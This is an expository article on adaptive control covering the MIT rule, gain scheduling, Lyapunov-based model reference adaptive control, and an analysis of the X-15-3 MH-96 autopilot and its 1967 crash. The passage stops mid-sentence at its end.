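# Adaptive control and safe learning under unknown parameters

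## What is adaptive control?

Adaptive control is the branch of control engineering that deals with controllers that change their own settings while they run. Engineers use it when they know the form of the equations that govern a machine but not the numbers in them, or when those numbers change during operation. The field grew out of autopilot design in the 1950s and has since spread to ships, chemical plants, mines and medical equipment.

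### An aircraft that changes in flight

An autopilot can control how fast an aircraft rolls about its long axis. The aircraft is the plant, the system under control. Its state, x, is the set of numbers that describes it at one moment, which in this example is just the roll rate. The control input, u, is the angle of the ailerons (hinged flaps on the wings), which the autopilot sets. A gust that rolls the aircraft is a disturbance. The autopilot repeatedly measures the roll rate and moves the ailerons in response, a process called feedback. The factor that converts a measured signal into an aileron angle is a gain.

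A simple model of the plant is

dx/dt = −a·x + b·u

Here the parameter a measures how strongly the air damps the roll, and the parameter b measures how much roll acceleration the ailerons produce per degree of deflection. Both rise as fuel burns off from the wing tanks, because the aircraft becomes easier to roll. If the speed doubles, a roughly doubles and b roughly quadruples.

Suppose the autopilot computes u = θ₁·r − θ₂·x, where r is the roll rate the pilot asks for and θ₁ and θ₂ are gains. *Adaptive Control* (Åström, 2020) works through a loop of this form with a = 1 and b = 0.5. The designer wants the plant to respond like dx/dt = −2x + 2r, a simulated system called the reference model. The gains that produce this response are θ₁ = 2/b = 4 and θ₂ = (2 − a)/b = 2.

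If the aircraft doubles its speed, so that a = 2 and b = 2, and the gains stay the same, the loop becomes dx/dt = −6x + 8r. It reacts three times as fast as the designer intended and settles a third above the roll rate the pilot requested. The right gains at this speed are θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0.

The loop can also become unstable, which is worse than a sloppy response. With constant gains, a deviation in this loop changes over time like e^(−(a + bθ₂)t). The loop is stable if a + bθ₂ is positive, because the deviation dies out, but if it is negative, even the deviation caused by a tiny gust grows without limit. No positive θ₂ can destabilize the toy model, but real actuators lag behind their commands, and with lag too much gain produces growing oscillations. Åström also simulates a plant with lag. An ordinary linear controller keeps it stable until the plant's own gain reaches twice its nominal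 value, and in the simulation that gain jumps to five times nominal.

### Robust control, gain scheduling and adaptation

One approach, robust control, is to use a single fixed controller that behaves acceptably over the whole range of parameters the designer expects. It needs no learning and works from the first instant. However, a controller designed for the whole range is usually not the best one for any particular parameter value, and if the range is too wide, no acceptable fixed controller may exist.

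Gain scheduling uses a table instead. The designer works out good gains for many operating conditions in advance, and the autopilot looks them up from measured quantities, such as speed and altitude in commercial jets. In *Adaptive Control*, Landau, Lozano and colleagues (2011) describe a scheduled controller on a line in Florange, France, that coats steel strip with zinc. Jets of air remove the excess zinc, but the sensor sits further down the line, so the delay before it measures the effect of an adjustment depends on the strip's speed, which can vary sixfold. Engineers divided the speeds into three bands and the distances between air jets and strip into three more, then designed a robust controller for each of the nine combinations. Average zinc use fell by 3%. A modern line uses about 40 tons a day.

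A table's weakness is that nothing checks the result. If ice changes how the wing behaves, the same speed and altitude still give the same entry, even though it is now wrong. Filling the table can also take many experiments and expensive sensors.

An adaptive controller changes its gains based on how the plant responds. Landau and colleagues therefore reserve the word "adaptive", in its full sense, for systems that use measured performance to adjust the controller's settings. By that standard, gain scheduling is at best "open-loop" adaptation, and robust control is not adaptation.

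Landau and colleagues also ran the alternatives against each other in simulation. Their plant oscillates naturally at 1 radian per second, and partway through the run this drops to 0.6. They deliberately designed the controllers from a simplified model that left out some fast behavior. The results were as follows:

- A conventional fixed controller did badly after the change.
- A robust controller was slightly slower before the change but stayed acceptable after it.
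- Adding adaptation to the conventional controller brought back the original performance after a transient, but left a persistent high-frequency oscillation. Filtering the data removed the oscillation and slowed the adaptation a little.
- Adding adaptation to the robust controller gave no such oscillation and a smaller initial peak, though the final performance was no better than the robust controller's own performance on the original plant.

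They advise doing the robust design first and then adding adaptation. The result comes from one simulated plant, but it shows that the approaches can be combined. A schedule can likewise handle the coarse changes while adaptation does the fine tuning.

An adaptive controller cannot control every plant. It relies on an assumption, which Landau and colleagues call fundamental, that for every possible value of the plant's parameters, some setting of the chosen controller structure meets the control objective. Adaptation only searches for that setting, so it cannot succeed if the structure has none that works.

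### Adjusting the controller or estimating the plant

An adaptive controller can find the right gains in two ways. Indirect adaptation estimates the plant's parameters and then computes a controller from the estimates. Direct adaptation adjusts the controller's parameters without first estimating the plant's.

A small example, adapted from one in Landau and colleagues, shows both. Let the state at the next time step be

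x(t+1) = α·x(t) + u(t)

with α = 1.2, so that without control the state grows by 20% a step. The designer does not know α and wants the state to halve at every step. The right control is u = −k·x with k = α − 0.5 = 0.7.

The indirect route keeps an estimate of α and subtracts 0.5 from it. Say the estimate starts at 0.6. Then k = 0.1, and a state of 1 should fall to 0.5. It actually rises to 1.1. The prediction error is 0.6, which is exactly how far the estimate was from the truth. Nearly all update rules in the field have the form

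new estimate = old estimate + adaptation gain × measured signal × prediction error

and with an adaptation gain of 1 the estimate jumps to the correct 1.2 in a single step. Real measurements contain noise, so designers use smaller adaptation gains and spread the correction over many steps.

The direct route starts by rewriting the same plant as x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) + k·x(t) + u(t). The unknown is then k itself, which the same update rule estimates without a separate design step. The two routes are equivalent in this example, but not in general. An indirect scheme can combine almost any estimator with almost any design method, while a direct scheme is simpler but works only for plants that meet fairly restrictive conditions.

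In that first step, when the state rose from 1 to 1.1, the controller computed its input as if its estimate of 0.6 were the true value. This is called certainty equivalence, and Åström (1989), in *Adaptive Control*, reports that practically all adaptive algorithms then in use relied on it. It makes design easy because any method for known plants can be used for unknown ones, but it ignores the uncertainty in the estimate. In the aircraft example, θ₁ = 2/b, so an indirect autopilot whose estimate of b passes close to zero will briefly command an enormous aileron movement.

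According to Annaswamy and Fradkov's *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021), acting optimally while still estimating the parameters is usually intractable, so researchers put stability first, accurate estimates second and optimal performance last. *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* (2025) concerns controllers that minimize a running cost in deviations and control effort. It notes that indirect versions can be unstable unless their estimates converge to the true values, so designers add test signals to the input. The 2025 paper uses direct adaptation to avoid needing a stabilizing controller or very good initial estimates at the start.

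### Two loops, one fast and one slow

An adaptive controller contains an ordinary feedback loop, which measures the state and sets the input, perhaps many times a second. A slower outer loop compares the plant's response with a prediction or a reference model and uses the difference to change the gains in the fast loop. Practical controllers often add a supervisory layer that switches adaptation off when conditions are unsuitable.

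An adaptive controller's gains typically change more slowly than the system's states. Åström shows that analysts can therefore treat the gains as constant while working out how the signals behave, then average the result to see which way the gains will drift. If the loop that adjusts the gains runs as fast as the feedback loop, the two can interact and destabilize each other.

Even with a clean separation, the mathematics gets hard quickly. The gains and the signals depend on each other, so the combined system is nonlinear even when the plant and the controller are each linear. Åström counts the equations for a small example, a plant with two states and four unknown parameters under direct adaptation. A simple gradient update gives a system of ten differential equations, and least-squares estimation adds ten more.

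### From autopilots to reinforcement learning

The US Air Force prompted the first work on adaptive control. Supersonic aircraft flew over such a wide range of speeds and altitudes that autopilots with constant gains could not control them adequately, and each new design took a long time. In 1958 Philip Whitaker's group at MIT proposed the reference-model scheme, with a simple rule for adjusting the gains. That year Rudolf Kalman also proposed the indirect approach and built a special-purpose computer to run it, though according to Åström it never worked.

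Åström calls this the brave era, when engineers developed an idea, simulated it and flew it without any analysis to back it up. The X-15 rocket plane was among the earliest aircraft with an adaptive controller. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky count nearly 200 successful flights in its program between 1959 and 1968, but one of the aircraft crashed on November 15, 1967.

Theory caught up slowly. In the mid-1960s several researchers replaced the MIT adjustment rule with rules derived from Lyapunov functions, energy-like quantities used to prove that a system is stable. The self-tuning regulator came out of process control in 1973. Full stability proofs for the main schemes followed around 1980, but they assumed nearly ideal conditions. By 1982 Charles Rohrs and colleagues were arguing that small disturbances and unmodeled dynamics, real behavior that the design equations leave out, could make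 these controllers fail. Researchers spent much of the 1980s addressing these weaknesses.

In the 1990s, researchers extended the methods to broad classes of nonlinear plants and began to use neural networks as adjustable parts of controllers. They also connected adaptive control with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behavior by trial and error from a reward signal. Richard Sutton and colleagues titled a 1992 paper "Reinforcement learning is direct adaptive optimal control." The two fields still differ in emphasis. Annaswamy and Fradkov point out that adaptive controllers work in real time without prior training, and that their guarantees depend on assumptions about the plant.

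### In industry

Some of the best-documented uses of adaptive control are on systems that nobody had a good model of. In 1973, researchers in Lund, Sweden, ran a self-tuning regulator on an ore crusher in Kiruna, 1,400 km away, over a home-made modem that passed data every 20 seconds. The crusher's power rose from 170 to 200 kW and, by Åström's account, production rose 15%. The same group tested adaptive autopilots on tankers in service and recorded 3% less fuel use than with conventional steering. The controllers' developers reported these gains, so the figures are probably on the favorable side, but they come from working equipment rather than simulation.

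Other applications are more routine. Åström mentions that over 4,000 dialysis machines had adaptive control by 1989. Wise and Lavretsky (2014), of Boeing, describe robust adaptive algorithms developed for the Joint Direct Attack Munition, a guided bomb, and first used in its 500-pound version.

Åström roughly estimated in 1989 that more than 100,000 industrial loops used adaptation or automatic tuning, a small fraction of all industrial loops. Unlike adaptation, automatic tuning finds good gains when an operator requests them and then stops, which Åström observed is often sufficient.

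### Stable, robust, correct, safe

Saying that an adaptive controller "works" can mean any of four things, and proving one of them does not prove the others.

In the classic proofs, an adaptive control system is stable if every signal stays bounded and the tracking error, the gap between the plant and the reference model, goes to zero. These proofs require that the plant has the form the designer assumed and that only its parameters are unknown. For the aircraft, the designer would typically have to know at least which way the ailerons push.

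A controller is robust if it still works when the assumptions behind its design are slightly wrong, for example when gusts blow, the airframe bends or the parameters drift. A controller with a valid stability proof can fail this test because the proof does not cover those conditions.

An adaptive controller often doesn't learn the true parameter values, and often it doesn't need to. In the slow aircraft example, with a = 1 and b = 0.5, if the pilot asks for a constant roll rate, the aircraft settles at exactly that rate whenever θ₁ = θ₂ + 2. The correct gains, 4 and 2, satisfy this, but so do 3 and 1. The tracking error is zero with either pair, so there is no error to drive the wrong gains toward the correct ones. To find the true values, the controller needs persistent excitation, meaning signals that stay varied enough to determine every parameter.

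Bounded signals do not guarantee that the aircraft stays within its safety limits, because the bound may lie far beyond what the wings can take. Annaswamy and Fradkov write of "guaranteed safe behavior" before learning is complete, but in context this means bounded signals and good tracking. That is weaker than remaining inside a safe set, the states in which every safety limit is respected. They treat hard limits on inputs and states as a separate problem, and these limits change the guarantees. When actuator output is limited, the results they survey guarantee bounded signals from any starting point if the plant is stable without control, but from only some starting points if it is not.

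## What went wrong when adaptation had no stability proof?

The MIT rule, the gain-adjustment rule from Whitaker's group, had no stability proof, and it can fail in an example small enough to solve by hand. The MH-96, the adaptive autopilot of one X-15 rocket plane, adjusted its gains by a different method but had no proof either. It flew well for nearly six years before the aircraft crashed in 1967.

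### The MIT rule

Suppose the designer knows everything about a plant except how strongly it responds to its input. The plant's output y follows

d²y/dt² + a·dy/dt + b·y = kₚ·θ·r

where r is the command, kₚ is the unknown strength, and θ is a gain that the controller can adjust. (Control engineers abbreviate the dynamics on the left as 1/(s² + as + b).) The reference model has the same left-hand side, but its right-hand side is kₘ·r, with a known kₘ. The plant therefore matches the model when θ = kₘ/kₚ.

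The MIT rule looks for that value by gradient descent. Its cost is half the square of the tracking error, e = y − yₘ, where yₘ is the model's output. It moves θ in the direction that lowers this cost:

dθ/dt = −(a positive constant) × e × ∂e/∂θ

The last factor is how much the error would change if θ were slightly larger. As long as θ stays constant, the plant's output settles to θ·kₚ/kₘ times the model's, so the factor is (kₚ/kₘ)·yₘ. The designer doesn't know kₚ but does know that it is positive, and can absorb the ratio into a single adaptation gain, g:

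dθ/dt = −g·e·yₘ

The rule lowers θ when the plant responds too strongly to a positive command, because e and yₘ are then both positive, and raises θ when the response is too weak. The problem comes from the derivation, which assumes that θ is constant even though the resulting rule changes it.

### Why a larger command can destabilize it

Let a, b, kₘ and kₚ all equal 1, so that the correct θ is also 1, and hold the command at a constant value R. Once the reference model has settled, yₘ = R. Subtracting the model's equation from the plant's gives

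d²e/dt² + de/dt + e = (θ − 1)·R

Differentiating this and putting in the MIT rule for dθ/dt gives an equation for the error alone:

d³e/dt³ + d²e/dt² + de/dt + g·R²·e = 0

By the Routh–Hurwitz criterion, a standard test on the coefficients, the solutions die out only if g·R² is less than 1. When g = 0.5 and R = 1, g·R² is 0.5, and the error oscillates with an amplitude that halves about every four seconds. Raising R to 2 increases g·R² to 2, and the amplitude then doubles about every four seconds. For this g, the loop becomes unstable above R ≈ 1.41. For other values of a, kₘ and kₚ, still with b = 1, the loop is unstable when g·kₘ·kₚ·R² exceeds a.

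The two cases have the same plant and controller, and differ only in that one operator command is twice as large as the other. Tests with only small commands would not have revealed the problem.

In a 2005 review of adaptive control failures, the control theorist Brian Anderson traced the problem to adaptation that runs as fast as the plant. In the example above, e and yₘ both grow in proportion to the command, so their product grows with the square of the command, and doubling R makes the adaptation four times as fast. If the plant responded instantly, θ would close most of the gap to its correct value in 2 seconds at R = 1 and in half a second at R = 2. But the plant's transients take about 2 seconds to fade. At R = 2, the rule therefore keeps changing θ before earlier changes have taken full effect, and by the time the error reaches zero, θ is well past its correct value.

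Reducing g to 0.05 raises the limit to R ≈ 4.5, but a larger command still makes the loop unstable. Dividing the update by 1 + yₘ² works better here, because g·R² becomes g·R²/(1 + R²), which never exceeds g. This solves the problem for this plant under constant commands, but not necessarily for varying commands or plants with more lag.

The problem also may not show up in a simple model. If the plant has only one state, like the roll model of the aircraft, the same calculation gives a second-order error equation with positive coefficients, and its solutions decay to zero for every R. An engineer who tried the MIT rule on that model would find no limit on R. This is one reason researchers turned to rules derived from a Lyapunov function, which start from the stability proof.

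### How the MH-96 set its gain

A B-52 carried the X-15 to 45,000 feet and released it. The X-15 then fired its rocket, coasted to the edge of space and glided back to land in about 12 minutes. During the flight, the force of the air on its control surfaces ranged from almost nothing to more than enough to tear the aircraft apart. Of the three X-15s, only the third, X-15-3, carried Honeywell's MH-96 adaptive flight control system. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the goal was an aircraft that responded to the stick in nearly the same way throughout the flight.

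The MH-96 treated the stick's position as a command for a rate of rotation. A simple reference model smoothed the command, with a time constant of half a second in pitch and a third of a second in roll. The controller then multiplied the difference between the model's rate and the measured rate by a large gain and used the result to move the control surfaces.

A large gain makes the aircraft's own characteristics matter less. In the roll model dx/dt = −a·x + b·u, let u = K·(xₘ − x), where xₘ is the reference model's roll rate. The aircraft's roll rate x then settles at b·K/(a + b·K) times xₘ. With K = 18, that is 90% of xₘ for the slow aircraft (a = 1, b = 0.5) and 95% for the fast one (a = 2, b = 2). The designer doesn't need to know a or b as long as K is known to be large enough.

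Real actuators lag, however, so every flight condition has a critical gain above which the loop oscillates. The MH-96 found this gain by raising its own until the loop neared oscillation. A filter picked out motion near the frequency at which the actuator loop would start to oscillate, and a circuit raised the gain when that motion was smaller than a fixed threshold and lowered it when the motion was larger. The gain would settle low in dense air, where the control surfaces are powerful, and climb to its maximum in thin air.

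This method assumes that motion at the chosen frequency means the gain is too high, and that its absence means the gain can go up. Thompson and Welsh, in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, a NASA account from 1970, describe how both parts of this assumption could fail. Turbulence, structural vibration, electrical noise and abrupt stick movements all contain some of the chosen frequency, so they could drive the gain too low. Very large, slow signals could saturate the electronics and mask a real oscillation, letting the gain rise past the critical value. The surfaces would then swing back and forth as fast as their actuators could move them, in a self-sustaining oscillation (a limit cycle).

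### A good record, with warnings

X-15-3 made 65 flights with the MH-96, starting in December 1961. NASA recorded only two persistent failures that affected the controller's performance, and the pilot noticed just one. In most phases of flight, pilots rated the aircraft about the same as the two X-15s with fixed gains. They rated it higher in thin air, especially during re-entry, when its higher gain damped out oscillations before the air thickened and the forces built up. One X-15 pilot called it "vastly superior" in ballistic flight and re-entry, and wrote that it left time to cross-check the instruments and even to sightsee.

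The pilots barely noticed the uniform response that the designers had worked for. Thompson and Welsh explain that a pilot decides what the aircraft should do and moves the stick until it does it, without keeping track of how far the stick has moved. The pilots did notice missing cues. The controller automatically canceled the changes in balance that normally come with lowering the landing gear or losing speed, so the aircraft could feel solid until it went out of control. This came from the rate-command design, which a fixed-gain controller could also use, and not from the adaptation.

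The gain was away from its critical value most of the time, usually without consequences, because even the minimum gain gave acceptable handling. On two flights, however, the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. The gain was far too high, so a modest pitch command saturated the system and used up all the available motion of the tail surfaces, which also controlled roll.

Neil Armstrong's X-15 flight of April 1962 had some of the same features. The aircraft skipped back out of the atmosphere during re-entry. Lorenzo, Grandhi and Takahashi reconstructed the flight in *Investigation of Stability and Control Shortcomings of the North American X-15* (2025). Flight data show the roll controller in a limit cycle 30 seconds before the skip, and the reconstruction puts the roll and yaw gains close to their maximum.

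### The flight of November 15, 1967

Major Michael Adams was to fly X-15-3 to about 250,000 feet and run several experiments. According to Barshi, Statler and Orr in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, the motor of an experimental probe on the right wingtip began to arc one minute after release, at about 90,000 feet. Management had not considered the probe flight-critical, so it had not required tests under flight conditions. The arcing disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes.

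The noise reached the circuit that detected oscillation, and the MH-96 lowered its gains. This would hardly have mattered in the lower atmosphere, but at high altitude the control surfaces have no air to push against, so the X-15 relied on small rocket thrusters that the MH-96 switched on and off automatically. The MH-96 used its own average gain as a proxy for thin air, turning the thrusters on when the gain reached 90% and off when it dropped to 60%. Because the gains were so low, the thrusters were off for nearly all of the flight above the atmosphere. Thompson and Welsh note that the cockpit had no indicator to show this.

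Adams had other problems by then. Warning lights had come on for the flight computer and the instruments. A planned wing-rocking maneuver went beyond its intended angles, and the aircraft began to drift slowly to the right. For one of the experiments, Adams had switched the main attitude display to a precision mode that pilots seldom used. Shortly after the peak, at around 261,000 feet, he took over with a separate stick that worked the thrusters directly. He then turned the aircraft further off its heading, apparently because he was reading the display as if it were in its normal mode. Ground control told him he was in "real good shape," and thirty-six seconds later he reported a spin.

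X-15-3 was by then flying sideways at nearly five times the speed of sound. It came out of the spin at about 120,000 feet, upside down and diving. The MH-96's gains were now wrong in the opposite direction. During the spin, large stick commands and fast rotation had masked the signals that normally reduced the gains, and every gain had risen to its maximum, which was far too high as the air thickened. Within seven seconds of the recovery, the tail surfaces were swinging through 20 degrees at their top speed of 26 degrees per second, and Adams no longer had effective control of pitch or roll. The aircraft broke apart 17 seconds later, and he was killed.

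*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the only one in aerospace to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight controller.

### Two explanations

The explanation best known to control theorists attributes the 1967 crash mainly to the controller. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the aircraft and reconstructed the MH-96. On a normal flight, the simulated aircraft followed its planned path closely, with an altitude error generally below 1% of the maximum altitude it reached. They then represented the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface, 80 seconds into the run. The simulated aircraft drifted in heading, stayed around 15 degrees off course near the peak, and fell into a spin with its adaptive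 gains oscillating, much as in 1967. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin.

Dydek and colleagues replaced the MH-96 with a modern design and subjected the new controller to the same failure. It combined a conventional baseline, with gains scheduled for ten points along the planned flight path, and an adaptive part with a stability proof that accounted for the limits on how far the control surfaces could move. It completed the flight about as well as it did with no failure, though the surfaces spent long periods at or near their limits. They concluded that with a modern controller, all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe, "without a single exception."

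In *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) used reconstructed flight data and simulation, and attributed the accident to a wider set of causes. In their analysis, failures of electrical power, flight control and instruments, combined with poor display design, affected both the pilot's decisions and the aircraft's motion. Barshi and colleagues also point to the ground controllers, who let the mission continue despite erratic telemetry and two reports of trouble from Adams. The flight would very likely have been recoverable if they had aborted the mission.

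The original investigation also blamed vertigo, according to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*. Barshi and colleagues treat this as speculation and found no evidence that disorientation affected Adams during the climb or the experiments.

The two explanations overlap at the end of the flight. Barshi and colleagues also conclude that the MH-96's limit cycle produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft, and that Adams would probably have prevented it by disengaging the MH-96 when he took manual control, as he was supposed to. The explanations differ on how the aircraft came to be flying sideways, and the second has better evidence on this point. Dydek and colleagues wrote that no recorded data from the crash were available, and reconstructed the events from radio transcripts. But Thompson and Welsh had published traces from the flight in 1970, including the pitch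 gain and the position of the right-hand surface's actuator. They describe falling gains, disarmed thrusters and a brief disengagement of the pitch and roll actuators, which Adams reset within about five seconds, but they report no lasting 80% loss in one surface.

### Would a modern controller have flown every flight safely?

In the simulation, a large, sudden, lopsided loss of control is enough to make a reconstructed MH-96 lose the aircraft, but at least one modern design survives the same loss. This is useful evidence about the two designs. Whether it also shows what would have happened to Adams depends on how closely the model matches the real flight, and there are several gaps between them.

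The biggest difference is that the simulated aircraft has no thrusters. Its four control inputs are the engine, two surfaces for pitch and roll, and the rudder. The simulation therefore can't reproduce the silent loss of the thrusters, which Thompson and Welsh place near the start of the trouble. It also can't reproduce a pilot misreading a display, because the simulated pilot is a feedback loop that steers toward the planned altitude and speed.

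The aerodynamic data are another weak point. Lorenzo and colleagues tried to reconstruct Armstrong's flight, but found the surviving wind-tunnel records inconsistent, with too few measurements of the aircraft turned sideways to the airflow. They judged the records insufficient for a full simulation of the aircraft's motion. Dydek and colleagues filled gaps in their model with flight measurements and theoretical estimates, and they acknowledge that it probably becomes inaccurate soon after the dive begins.

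The published comparison also makes it hard to tell how much of the recovery was due to adaptation, because it covers only the two complete designs. The modern controller measures more of the aircraft's motion than the MH-96, accounts for the way roll and yaw affect each other, and has a well-designed baseline. A run with the baseline alone would help to separate these effects. The stability proof is also limited because it uses approximations that hold near the planned path, and an aircraft spinning at Mach 5 is far from that path.

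One simulated mission with one failure can't support a claim about "all of the 200 flights," and only 65 of the program's 199 flights used the MH-96. Supporting that claim would require testing the modern design on many missions and with many kinds of failure, including the electrical noise that actually occurred, and with unmodeled dynamics that might cause problems the MH-96 never had. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky are more careful in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010). They present "how and what if" scenarios and say that the interplay of controller and aircraft "might have led" to the crash.

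The modern design adjusts its parameters from the tracking error and keeps them within a known bound, instead of raising its gain until something oscillates. It probably would not have entered that limit cycle after the spin, so Adams might have had a chance to pull out of the dive. It's much less clear that the design would have prevented the spin.

Thompson and Welsh thought that faster actuators, or separate surfaces for pitch and roll, would have prevented the final loss of control. They also questioned whether the X-15 had needed an adaptive controller, since the fixed-gain aircraft handled satisfactorily beyond Mach 6. But they did not excuse the MH-96, because its purpose was to cope with unexpected conditions. NASA later chose an adaptive controller for its Space Launch System rocket that borrows concepts from the X-15's, according to NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform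 for Knowledge*.

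## How can a controller learn and provably stay stable?

The update rules that replaced the MIT rule in the 1960s come from a stability proof. The designer first chooses a Lyapunov function, then looks for an update rule that keeps it from increasing. Annaswamy and Fradkov trace the idea to Grayson in 1963, Shackcloth and Butchart in 1965 and Parks in 1966. Engineers call the resulting method model reference adaptive control, or MRAC. It is still the usual starting point. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) uses it to represent adaptive control in a tutorial for both fields.

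### The plant and the ideal gain

The whole method fits on a plant with one state and one unknown number:

dx/dt = a·x + u

The true value of a is 1, but the designer doesn't know this. Without control, any deviation from zero grows 2.7-fold every second. The designer wants the plant to respond like the reference model

dxₘ/dt = −2xₘ + 2r

which settles at the command r with a time constant of half a second. The controller is u = −k·x + 2r, with an adjustable gain k, so the closed loop is dx/dt = (a − k)·x + 2r. This matches the reference model if k = a + 2 = 3. Call that ideal gain k*. Any k above 1 would stabilize the plant, but only k = 3 gives the response the designer asked for.

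The tracking error is e = x − xₘ. Subtracting the model's equation from the plant's, and replacing a with k* − 2, gives

de/dt = −2e − (k − k*)·x

The term −2e pulls the error towards zero at the model's rate. The other term is the effect of the wrong gain, and the designer can't calculate it because k* is unknown.

### Getting the update rule from the proof

The obvious energy to try is e²/2. Its rate of change is e·de/dt = −2e² − (k − k*)·e·x. The first part is never positive, but the second can have either sign, so this attempt proves nothing. The fix is to count the gain error as energy too:

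V = e²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2g)

where g is a positive number, the adaptation gain. Since k* is constant, the new term changes at the rate (k − k*)·(dk/dt)/g. Adding everything up,

dV/dt = −2e² + (k − k*)·[(dk/dt)/g − e·x]

The designer doesn't know the factor k − k*, but can measure or choose everything inside the brackets. Making the brackets zero gives the update rule

dk/dt = g·e·x

and leaves dV/dt = −2e², which is never positive. The unknown k* appears in the proof but not in the rule, so the controller can run without it.

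*Adaptive Control Lectures* (2024) applies the same method to an aircraft's roll rate. For the autopilot in the first section, u = θ₁·r − θ₂·x, the update rules are dθ₁/dt = −g₁·e·r and dθ₂/dt = g₂·e·x. If the aircraft rolls faster than the model while the pilot commands a positive rate, the autopilot reduces the gain on the command and increases the gain on the feedback.

These rules look like gradient descent, and Gaudio, Gibson and colleagues (2019), in *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning*, note that for a certain class of plants the stability argument produces the same formula. However, the quantity being descended is different from the MIT rule's. In Annaswamy and Fradkov's account, it combines the error with the error's rate of change, which for this plant comes to d(e²/2)/dt + 2e². A change in k alters the rate of change immediately, whereas the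 MIT rule relied on the effect of k on the error itself, which appears only after the plant has had time to respond.

### Why the error goes to zero

V never increases, so it never exceeds its starting value V(0). This bounds e and k − k*. The reference model is stable, so xₘ is bounded as long as the commands are. Then x = e + xₘ and u are also bounded, even though the plant is unstable and k may start too low to stabilize it.

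This doesn't yet show that the error goes to zero. The standard Lyapunov theorem for convergence doesn't apply, because dV/dt is zero whenever e is zero, whatever the value of k. The missing step is to bound the total area under the curve of e² over all time. V starts at V(0), can't go below zero, and falls at the rate 2e², so that area is at most V(0)/2.

A finite area isn't enough either, because a curve could keep spiking to 1 forever and still have a finite area if each spike were half as wide as the one before. By Barbalat's lemma, as stated in *Convergence of incremental adaptive systems* (2013), a uniformly continuous function goes to zero if its integral has a finite limit. "Uniformly continuous" means, roughly, that the curve can't become arbitrarily steep. Here e, k and x are all bounded, so de/dt is bounded too. A spike of a given height then needs a minimum width, and infinitely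 many of them would have infinite area, so e must go to zero.

*On Adaptive Control with Closed-loop Reference Models* (Gibson, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2013) gives essentially this proof for a slightly harder plant, in which the strength of the input is also unknown.

### The example solved exactly

Now set r = 0 and start the model at xₘ = 0, where it stays. The error is then just x, and the controller's job is to bring x to zero. Start at x = 1 and k = 0:

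dx/dt = (1 − k)·x

dk/dt = g·x²

The gain k can only increase. At first it is too low, so x grows. Once k passes 1, x starts to shrink, so k keeps rising but more and more slowly.

The quantity g·x² + (k − 1)² stays constant throughout, because its rate of change is 2g·(1 − k)·x² + 2g·(k − 1)·x² = 0. At the start it equals g + 1. This is enough to find both the peak and the end point without solving the equations:

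- x is largest when k = 1, where x = √(1 + 1/g).
- k stops when x reaches zero, at k = 1 + √(1 + g).

With g = 1, x climbs to 1.41 in about 0.6 seconds and then decays, while k settles at 2.41. With g = 100, x peaks near 1.005 after a hundredth of a second, but k ends at about 11. The table adds two more values of g and gives the bound on x that follows from V alone, √(1 + 9/g), and the largest control input in each run.

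| Adaptation gain g | Largest x | Limit on x from V | Final k | Largest size of u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10.0 | 30.0 | 2.0 | 13.1 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.16 | 2.41 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 1.005 | 1.04 | 11.0 | 5.8 |
| 10,000 | 1.00005 | 1.0005 | 101 | 50.7 |

### Stable with the wrong gain

None of these runs finds k = 3. With g = 1 the state ends up decaying at a rate of 1.41 per second instead of the intended 2. Once x is practically zero there is no error left to correct, so the gain stays where it is. (A steady nonzero command would bring k to 3 on this plant. The general conditions for finding the true parameters are the subject of the next section.)

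With g = 100, the gain moves away from its correct value, starting 3 too low and finishing about 8 too high. V still falls, because dividing by 2g gives the gain error very little weight. So a falling V is evidence that the loop is stable, but not that the estimate is improving.

The stability proof above covers the loop with adaptation running, so it doesn't show whether the final gain would still work with adaptation switched off. In this example it would, because k ends above 1 from every start except x exactly zero. In *Asymptotic properties of adaptive nonlinear stabilizers*, Krstic (1995) proves that the estimates settle at constant values for a class of nonlinear plants, then asks the same question about those plants.

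Karafyllis, Aslanidis and Krstic (2023) write in *Adaptive Regulation with Global KL Guarantees* that calling an adaptive system "asymptotically stable" when it lacks persistent excitation typically indicates "insufficient understanding of stability concepts." Where such a system comes to rest depends on where it started, and some of the resting points are unstable.

One such point in the example is x = 0 with k = 0. The plant can stay there forever, but a nudge to x = 0.001 makes the state grow. The update depends on x², so the controller learns almost nothing at first. With g = 1, the state grows a thousandfold in about 7.6 seconds, peaking at 1.0 before the gain brings it back down. A nudge a thousand times smaller would lead to almost the same peak, but later.

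Convergence can also be arbitrarily slow. If k starts at 1 and x at 0.01, again with g = 1, k settles at 1.01, so x takes about 130 seconds to halve. If x starts at 0.001, halving takes about 1,300 seconds. The theorem guarantees that the error goes to zero, but not by any particular time.

### Limiting the transient

The proof shows that the error never exceeds √(2V(0)), but V(0) depends on k*, which the designer doesn't know. If the true a were 10 instead of 1, the same controller with g = 1 would let x reach 10 and would push k to about 20. A designer who is confident that a is between 0 and 10 can calculate a worst-case limit of √(1 + 144/g). A designer who knows nothing about the size of a can't say in advance how large the transient will be.

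Increasing g shrinks the peak in x, as the table shows, but the final gain grows roughly like √g, and so does the peak control input. *Design and Analysis of a Novel L1 Adaptive Control Architecture* states more generally that raising the adaptation gain in MRAC doesn't reduce the bound on the control signal. A gain of 101 is harmless in this example because dx/dt = x + u has no lag, but it may be harmful on a real plant, as the MH-96's limit cycle showed.

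Fast adaptation has another cost on richer problems, which is oscillation. Gibson and colleagues call it a universal observation that the errors converge in an oscillating way, and that the oscillations increase with the adaptation gain. Their remedy is to feed the tracking error back into the reference model. In the notation used here, the model becomes

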